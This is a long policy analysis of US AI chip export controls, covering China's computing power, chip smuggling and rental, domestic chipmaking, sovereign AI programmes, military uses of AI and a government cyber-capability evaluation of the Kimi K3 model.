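China's total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. About two-thirds of that comes from foreign chips, even if all of Huawei's chips are counted as Chinese. Google's own chips alone come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

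The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked backwards from what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

A Chinese official said in a speech that the country's AI computing power was 1,590 million trillion operations a second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

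### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell.

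The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. A single case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced charges over servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were of Nvidia's newest generation. Both estimates build on work by CNAS (2025), so they aren't independent. CNAS found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

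Trade statistics provide some separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries often record the same trade differently and the figures don't show which chips were in the servers.

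### The Megaspeed investigation

Two cases account for almost 90% of the publicly alleged total in Epoch AI's count, one involving Super Micro servers and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 were not necessarily in China. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

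The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report, based on Malaysian trade records, that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. If the report is right, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not keep its chips from Megaspeed.

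Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, which began in March 2026 and involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They added a Chinese businessman as a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he conspired to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say he financed purchases and used companies he controlled to hide who the servers were for, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling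 scheme* (2026).

*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that one of the original defendants signed a plea agreement in September and another pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Prosecutors have not charged the Megaspeed executive described in the indictment. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, so if they overlap, its tally may count some chips twice.

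### Chips that stay outside China

Chinese companies have also used chips that never enter China. Some belonged to their foreign subsidiaries, and exporters may have supplied those subsidiaries without a licence in the year before the May 2026 guidance. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, relays a Reuters report in which a single anonymous source in the chip supply chain put the number of chips involved in the hundreds of thousands. McGuire had written in December 2025 that there was no evidence of even one large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

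Renting is probably the largest source, and the least well measured. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese customers would need to rent only a ninth of these to reach ChinaTalk's median. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion contract that gives the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. These chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, some 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

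Chinese developers seem able to use distant chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but the chips have to be close to one another, not to the developer. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

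Many Chinese customers have reserved computing power in the region for five to seven years, so the November rule affects contracts that were meant to run into the 2030s. If officials enforce the rule strictly, China could lose more computing power than it would if all smuggling stopped. But officials can license large rentals. None of the estimates so far covers the period after the rule.

### A large gap in chips and a small one in models

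The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these figures suggest. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. If a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed, China's lag is shorter. The gap between open and closed models was wider in hacking ability, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October estimate. Both figures exclude any lead American companies have in unreleased models.

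By ChinaTalk's estimate, the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train a leading model grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's chips would be about 15 months behind. A three-month gap is much smaller than this rough calculation would lead one to expect.

Leading models also improve because researchers find ways to get more from each chip, and Chinese developers can read many of the same papers. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it once did in image recognition. Chips and methods together then raise the effective computing power behind leading models about tenfold a year, so a sixfold shortage of chips puts Chinese developers only nine months behind. The shortage may also push them to work harder on efficiency.

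The six-to-one ratio includes smuggled and rented chips. Without them, the ratio would be about fourteen to one, and the 15 months would become 22.

**Distillation.** Learning from an American model's answers can shorten the lag further, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into its best model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be less than 4% of China's estimated computing power, so one or two Chinese developers can still assemble a large cluster. American companies need many of their chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments. The shortage should therefore affect how many people a Chinese model can serve, and how many ideas its developers can test, before it affects the quality of the best model.

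There is some evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called it the company's main constraint. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia's. This suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but a three-month gap makes it hard to argue that they have locked China out of advanced AI.

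### What China would have had without the controls

A small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might be ahead without them. Huawei's small output doesn't prove that they worked either, since China might have bought fewer chips than American officials fear. A fair test would need an estimate of how much computing power China would have had if it could buy chips freely.

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China had acquired the same share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have had 4 to 5 million instead of 2.8 million. By this estimate, the controls reduced China's computing power by about 30–45%. The reduction is close to zero if China's actual total is at the top of ChinaTalk's range, and more than half if it is at the bottom.

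The old revenue share is an imperfect guide because it also included products such as graphics cards for games. China's share would probably have fallen anyway when American companies began spending heavily on data centres. McGuire finds that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, but thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get the chips. If so, the controls are partly responsible for their low spending, and we can't use it to predict what they would have bought without the controls.

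The 5 million Huawei chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have provided about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for 40 million stacks of HBM. Many Chinese customers would have preferred Nvidia's chips if they could buy them, so it would be wrong to add the losses of Huawei and Nvidia chips together.

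The effect is likely to grow, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Nvidia's expected output in 2026 is larger than everything sold from 2022 to 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January 2026 rule could allow China up to a million H200s or similar chips. Together with Huawei's output, that would be about 8% of what Nvidia makes in the year. China's final share depends on how much computing power it smuggles and rents, and on whether its government lets companies import the H200s.

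The biggest gap in the data is on who rents chips outside China. ChinaTalk suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and tell the American government which ones are Chinese. Licence applications under the November rule should supply some of this information, though only for rentals above the threshold and from companies that apply.

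## Have the controls sped up independent development?

A Chinese company that gets a licence for H200s still has to decide how far to rely on them, because after Washington's reversals over the H20 it can't be sure what it will be able to buy next year. Critics of the controls argue that this uncertainty has pushed China to build a chip industry that it would otherwise have built more slowly, or not at all.

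### When building beats buying

A buyer has good reason to build its own supply when the expected loss from a cut-off is larger than the extra cost of building instead of buying. This condition can be written as *p* × *D* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of a cut-off, *D* is the damage it would do, and *C* is the extra cost.

To use invented figures, suppose a country would lose $20 billion if it suddenly could not import AI chips, and making its own would cost $2 billion more than importing them. Making its own would be worth the extra cost if the chance of a cut-off were above 10%.

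| Situation | Chance of a cut-off | Expected loss | Extra cost of building | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2% | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | Buy |
| Threat of a ban | 15% | $3 billion | $2 billion | Build |
| Ban on chips | 100% | $20 billion | $2 billion | Build |
| Ban on chips and chipmaking tools | 100% | $20 billion | $12 billion | Build |
| Partial sale that the buyer expects to last | 5% | $1 billion | $4 billion | Buy |
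| Partial sale that the buyer doubts | 30% | $6 billion | $4 billion | Build |

As with GPS, the threat alone makes building worthwhile, and a ban on chips makes it clearly worthwhile. Adding chipmaking tools to the ban doesn't change the decision here, but it makes building much more expensive and probably slower. If the extra cost rose above $20 billion, the buyer would do better to go without.

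A partial sale raises the cost of building in a different way, by taking customers from domestic chipmakers, who then lose the income and experience that would have made their own products cheaper. Howard Lutnick used this reasoning to argue for selling China the H20. But the strategy works only if the buyer expects the sales to continue. In the example, the buyer should build anyway if it puts the chance of a cut-off above 20%.

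A government may want its companies to use domestic chips even when they would rather have Nvidia's, because a company considers only its own lost business, while the government also considers the harm to its armed forces and other industries. To get companies to use domestic chips, the government can pay part of the extra cost or restrict imports.

### Who supplies China's AI chips?

Estimates of the Chinese market differ in what they count. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports an interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure for the years before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites an estimate for 2024 by analysts at Bernstein. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce, which measures shares of the AI server market. TechNode's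 *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites another research firm, IDC, which counts chips shipped.

| Period | Who made the estimate | Foreign share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Huang | About 95% (Nvidia alone) |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 66% (Nvidia alone) |
| 2025 | TrendForce | 34% (all foreign suppliers) |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% (Nvidia alone) |
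| 2026, forecast | TrendForce | 21% (all foreign suppliers) |

The figures don't form a single series, but they leave little doubt that shipments are shifting from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. According to IDC, Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year, to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market and Cambricon had 5%.

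Huang has said that Nvidia's share in China has "dropped to zero", and Huawei's Eric Xu says that his company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian trade report. Neither claim matches IDC's count. Huang may have meant only Nvidia's direct sales, and he has an interest in making the controls look self-defeating. The Chinese news site Phoenix points out in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200.

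The mix of products matters a great deal because chips differ in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's average chip in 2026 has about 60% of the computing power of an H100. Huawei supplied more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia in those six months if Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all H20s, but half as much if they were all H200s.

Revenue is also a poor measure of quality, because customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips will pay more for whatever is available. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60% because components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip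 reign* (2026).

### Better chips, or only more of them?

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR with a process of roughly the 7-nanometre generation, using older immersion lithography machines. It gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make and package, against about three months for a similar chip at TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to increase its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own. If these plans succeed, China will have many more chips, but new factories with the same machines won't make each chip much more powerful.

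Progress in memory is harder to judge. The Ascend 950 series is Huawei's first to use memory that the company designed itself, in partnership with CXMT, but Huawei has revealed little about how much of it the two companies can produce.

Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell chipmaking machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, but none sells a machine for printing circuits that matches ASML's best. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

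Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027 and the Ascend 970 from 2028, and says each generation will double the computing power of the one before. That would be fast progress, but it would close the gap with Nvidia only if Nvidia's chips improved more slowly. When The Straits Times previewed the Ascend 960 in September 2026, analysts were waiting to see whether it would be powerful enough to train leading models. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. The trade publication DIGITIMES drew the same distinction in a July headline, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

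To make up for weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity as comparable Nvidia equipment. This is less of a problem in a country with plenty of power, but it still adds to the cost of every answer an AI model produces.

The change in software may last longer. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, so switching to another company's chips is expensive. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and their software, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. It also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each large developer that switches fixes problems that the next would have faced, which lowers the extra cost of using Chinese chips, and those fixes would remain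 even if the controls were later lifted.

### Was Beijing doing this anyway?

The Chinese government was funding efforts to make the country independent in chips long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. A year later its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic producers to supply 70% of core components and materials by 2025. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in 2024 with 344 billion.

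The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. By this measure, state funding grew only somewhat faster after the chip controls than before. It's a rough measure, because local governments and state banks also support chipmakers. There was also American pressure before 2022, since the United States had blacklisted Huawei five months before the second fund was set up.

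Subsidies had done much less to win over customers. If Huang's figure is roughly right, Chinese companies were still buying nearly all their advanced AI chips from Nvidia after eight years of national chip funds. Nvidia's chips were better, its software was familiar, and individual companies had little reason to accept a worse product for the sake of national independence. The controls took the better product away, so Huawei and Cambricon gained large customers who would report faults, adapt their software and help pay for the next generation.

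Beijing has since helped keep those customers with Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies need their government's approval even to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). The two governments' rules for the H200 also conflicted. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chip only inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders for the H200 but had not shipped any.

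Part of Nvidia's decline in 2026 was therefore China's choice, but the controls may have influenced that choice. After H20 sales were cut off, Chinese officials had good reason to expect another cut-off and to treat H200 sales as limited and possibly temporary.

Chinese buyers also seem to be reacting to the threat of controls on other products. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips since 2022. The shift is clearest in older, mass-produced chips, which the controls mostly don't cover. CSIS attributes the shift to the controls, but Chinese capacity for these older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, so cheap supply must explain some of it.

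The controls probably brought forward the switch to Chinese AI chips by several years, because they gave domestic producers customers that subsidies had not provided. It is much less clear that they brought forward a Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's. The restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory make such a chip harder to produce, and Huawei lost access to TSMC, which could have made better processors for it than SMIC can.

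### What economists have measured

Several studies compare Chinese companies affected by American controls with similar unaffected companies. The most striking evidence that controls encourage research comes from a 2007 American rule that required licences for certain dual-use goods if they were for military use in China. Officials first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that had imported the remaining products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

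Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so sellers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, who had lost their American competitors, more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.

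These effects are large, but the comparison isn't perfect. Officials chose which products to drop partly by their military value and by whether China could get them elsewhere, so companies that depended on the remaining products may have had more reason to do research even without the rule. A patent is also not a working product. And the goods covered in 2007 were presumably easier to copy, on the whole, than a modern AI chip.

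Research on the Entity List, the American blacklist that includes Huawei and SMIC, is less consistent. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared blacklisted companies with others that had similar patent records. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when weighted by how often later patents cited them. The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. The other blacklisted companies were no less inventive afterwards, and on some measures they applied for more patents.

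Two studies of Chinese companies over almost the same years disagree about whether export restrictions raised research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies using data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase. The published version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reports that companies under the strictest licensing policy received more financial support from the Chinese government. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* follows companies on Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and finds that blacklisting significantly raised both research spending and patent applications. The result seems to depend on which companies are used for comparison, which is a reason not to put much weight on any one estimate.

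The damage to blacklisted companies is easier to see. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that blacklisting cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Blacklisting had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies shrank but on average stayed in business. A smaller company can still spend more on research if it believes its survival depends on that research, or if the government pays.

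*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that blacklisted companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also appear to have bought more from existing suppliers in third countries. American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would resell the goods. The risk of losing American suppliers gives even unlisted Chinese companies a reason to look for domestic ones.

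Two of the studies suggest that controls help the companies that make substitutes more than the companies that need them. Liu and colleagues found that patent growth was most concentrated among domestic suppliers of the controlled goods, and Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in fields whose technology blacklisted companies use. For AI, this suggests that the beneficiaries would be Chinese makers of memory and chipmaking tools. But none of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules, and most of their data end too early to do so.

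Controls may also slow the flow of ideas between the United States and China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patents in fields that the United States restricts with patents in other fields. In the restricted fields, American applications in China fell by 12–40%, while applications by Chinese inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese engineers can still read the American patents online, so the decline probably reflects where American companies expect to do business more than what China can learn.

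### What can other countries build for themselves?

The AI Diffusion Rule left India, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 European Union members off its list of close allies. The directive of June 2026 then showed that even the closest allies could lose access to an American model overnight. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear.

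Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for AI they can control themselves, though it covers anything from a domestic chip industry to a chatbot in the national language. Most of the large programmes began before June 2026, so the directive can't have caused them. In February 2025, the month after the Diffusion Rule, the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. The rule may have added some urgency, but Europe also wanted jobs and competitive companies.

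InvestAI is meant to pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of that size costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips. The European centres would also use imported chips and electricity that costs industrial users about twice as much as in the United States.

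The Gulf states have tried to reduce the risk of losing access to American chips instead of preparing to do without them. The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. To get American chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on similar terms.

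India has focused on using AI. Its government supports Sarvam, a company that trains models on Indian languages for services such as health and education, but it relies on foreign money and chips. Japan pays for some domestic models and computing power as a backup while it continues to buy from abroad.

None of these countries is close to independence. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to building leading models by itself. They cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that leaves an American cloud company for its own data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on an American company, but for chips instead of cloud services.

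Smaller steps cost much less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running an existing model on domestic servers for government and essential services costs tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. In another invented example, if losing access to foreign models would cost a country $2 billion, a $100 million backup is worth having once the chance of a cut-off is above 5%. Training a leading model would not be worth it at any probability, because it costs several billion dollars.

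A backup of this kind will usually be less capable than the best models. It is good enough for much routine work, including sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but a hospital or power company may face attackers who use newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that governments also negotiate guaranteed access with the countries that produce the leading models.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that wants to protect itself against American restrictions may end up relying on China. A July 2026 analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics argued that improvised American controls on models could help China in this way. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the analysis also warned that the Chinese government might stop its companies from releasing future models, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. The US government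 was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that same month. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough chips to run them. A government that does so can keep using the model it has, but it still depends on a foreign company and that company's government for the next one.

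## Has military AI spread despite the controls?

BIS justified its chip controls partly on the grounds that advanced chips could help weapons designers. But a state can use AI in war without a leading model of its own, and many military uses need few or no controlled chips.

| Military use | Computing power needed | Can it run on chips outside entry 3A090? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone | One small processor on board, and a graphics card or two to train the model | Yes |
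| Decision support, such as summarising reports or comparing plans | One graphics card for a small language model, or about 18 H100s for one of the largest | Yes, with a small model |
| Cyber operations | Similar for each copy of the model, with more copies for more attacks | Partly, since the strongest open-weight models need data-centre chips |
| Training a leading model | Tens of thousands of AI chips for months | Only slowly and at great expense |

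The differences come mainly from the size of the models. A recognition model with, say, 25 million weights takes up 50 megabytes, and Kimi K3 has more than 100,000 times as many weights. Some language models fall between the two, such as the 32-billion-weight one that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Compressed to four bits per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory. An army could use it to sort and summarise reports without connecting to outside servers, although it would make more mistakes than a larger model.

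### Small AI processors in Russian weapons

Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules are small computers for robots and cameras, and the Orin NX version is smaller than a bank card. Nvidia advertises 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the Orin NX, but half of that comes from skipping zeros, which the American rules don't count. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 50 × 8, or 400, well below 1,600, the lowest TPP in entry 3A090. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, distinguishes AI accelerators, which the rules control, from hardware that runs models locally, which they don't.

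Russia faces much wider restrictions than China does. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share a list of 50 high-priority items that Russia needs for its weapons, identified by customs code. Integrated circuits of all kinds are in the top tier. Exporters and banks are supposed to look closely at any sale of these goods if the goods might end up in Russia.

Jetson modules have reached Russian weapons despite export controls. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service examined a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. It contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, according to *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025). DroneXL (2025) describes another Russian drone used near Sumy, the V2U, which has a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board and uses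 image recognition to find targets without constant human input. Such a drone is harder to stop by jamming its radio link, because it can continue the attack after losing contact with its operator.

In August 2026 Ukraine reported finding an Nvidia module, the Jetson Orin NX, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and OODA Loop notes that the Orin NX came out a year later, so the module can't have come from stock Russia bought before the war. Nvidia replied that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels" and that it cannot track products after selling them.

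It is unclear how many Russian weapons carry such modules. Ukraine keeps a public database of foreign parts recovered from them. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) found that only nine of the database's 6,377 component records in November 2026 named Nvidia as the manufacturer, covering six kinds of drone and the missile. Each record identifies a part found in a type of weapon, so the nine could represent a few modules or several thousand.

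Ukraine also has an interest in persuading its partners to tighten sanctions. TechRadar cautioned that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside a recovered Molniya, another Russian drone said to use a Jetson. Finding a processor in the wreckage also doesn't establish what its software did, and it may only have handled video. Still, Ukraine has reported Jetson modules in several kinds of weapon over more than a year, and Nvidia did not dispute that one was in the missile.

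Most of the other parts in these drones come from places where Western controls have less influence. Ukrainian intelligence found that the great majority of the V2U's components, including its engine and power supply, were Chinese. A Ukrainian colonel quoted in Odessa Journal's *Shahed drones now include up to 50 foreign-made components* said about 50 parts in each Shahed come from China and Taiwan. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) lists a Chinese camera from the newer, jet-powered Geran-4. Chinese companies also make small AI processors, so Russia could probably replace the Jetson if it had to, though it would have to rewrite some software.

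### Higher prices without a shortage

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs records to trace more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products that reached Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*). The products went through more than 300 intermediary companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. Most of the products were already under American or European sanctions when they were shipped.

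The $108 million is small beside the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case, but it could equip many drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 Shahed-type drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. At that rate Russia would launch about 37,000 strike drones a year. If a module cost $1,000 through intermediaries, putting one in every strike drone would cost $37 million a year. The $108 million would cover almost three years, although some of it must have gone on other Nvidia products.

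Broader estimates also suggest the controls have raised Russia's costs more than they have reduced its supplies. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the invasion. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries.

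A price increase of that size matters for machine tools and other expensive equipment, and it leaves Russia with less money for everything else. It matters much less for a drone's processor, because doubling the price of a $600 module adds $600 to a weapon that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Without the controls, Russia would no doubt have built its drones more cheaply, and perhaps sooner. But CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates Russia's first delivery of Iranian Shaheds to August 2022, and within three years Russia was adding AI processors to its own versions.

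### What the Chinese military buys

China's armed forces have long bought American AI chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, and American companies designed nearly all of them. Most of those purchases were legal at the time.

Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities kept buying restricted Nvidia chips in small batches after the October 2022 export controls, according to tender documents Reuters reported on in January 2024. A military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s and later one H100. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States had already blacklisted, bought six A100s to train a model.

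Six A100s are more than enough to train a system that recognises ships in satellite photographs, though not a leading language model. Purchases on this scale are extremely hard to prevent, because six chips fit in one server and a smuggler can get them from almost any reseller. The tenders probably leave out a good deal of military chip use, since a military buyer can keep sensitive purchases secret or have a civilian company do the computing.

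Chinese open-weight models have made it easier for the country's armed forces to use AI without training large models themselves. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. That February, the state arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. These are purchase requests and a sales display, so they don't establish that a working system is in the field. But they fit SIPRI's broader finding that arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data for military systems.

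The Chinese military used American models before Chinese ones were good enough. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military question-answering tool built on Meta's Llama, whose licence forbade military use. American chip controls could not prevent this, and the later export control on model weights would have exempted Llama because its weights were open.

### How evaluators tested Kimi K3

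Outsiders can measure hacking better than any other military use of AI, because they can give different models the same task. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a two-part test of Kimi K3, described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can build an attack from a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets partial credit for each stage: reaching the faulty code, making it crash, reading and changing the browser's memory, and finally running any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never completed the last stage and scored 32% from partial credit. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study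 shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%.

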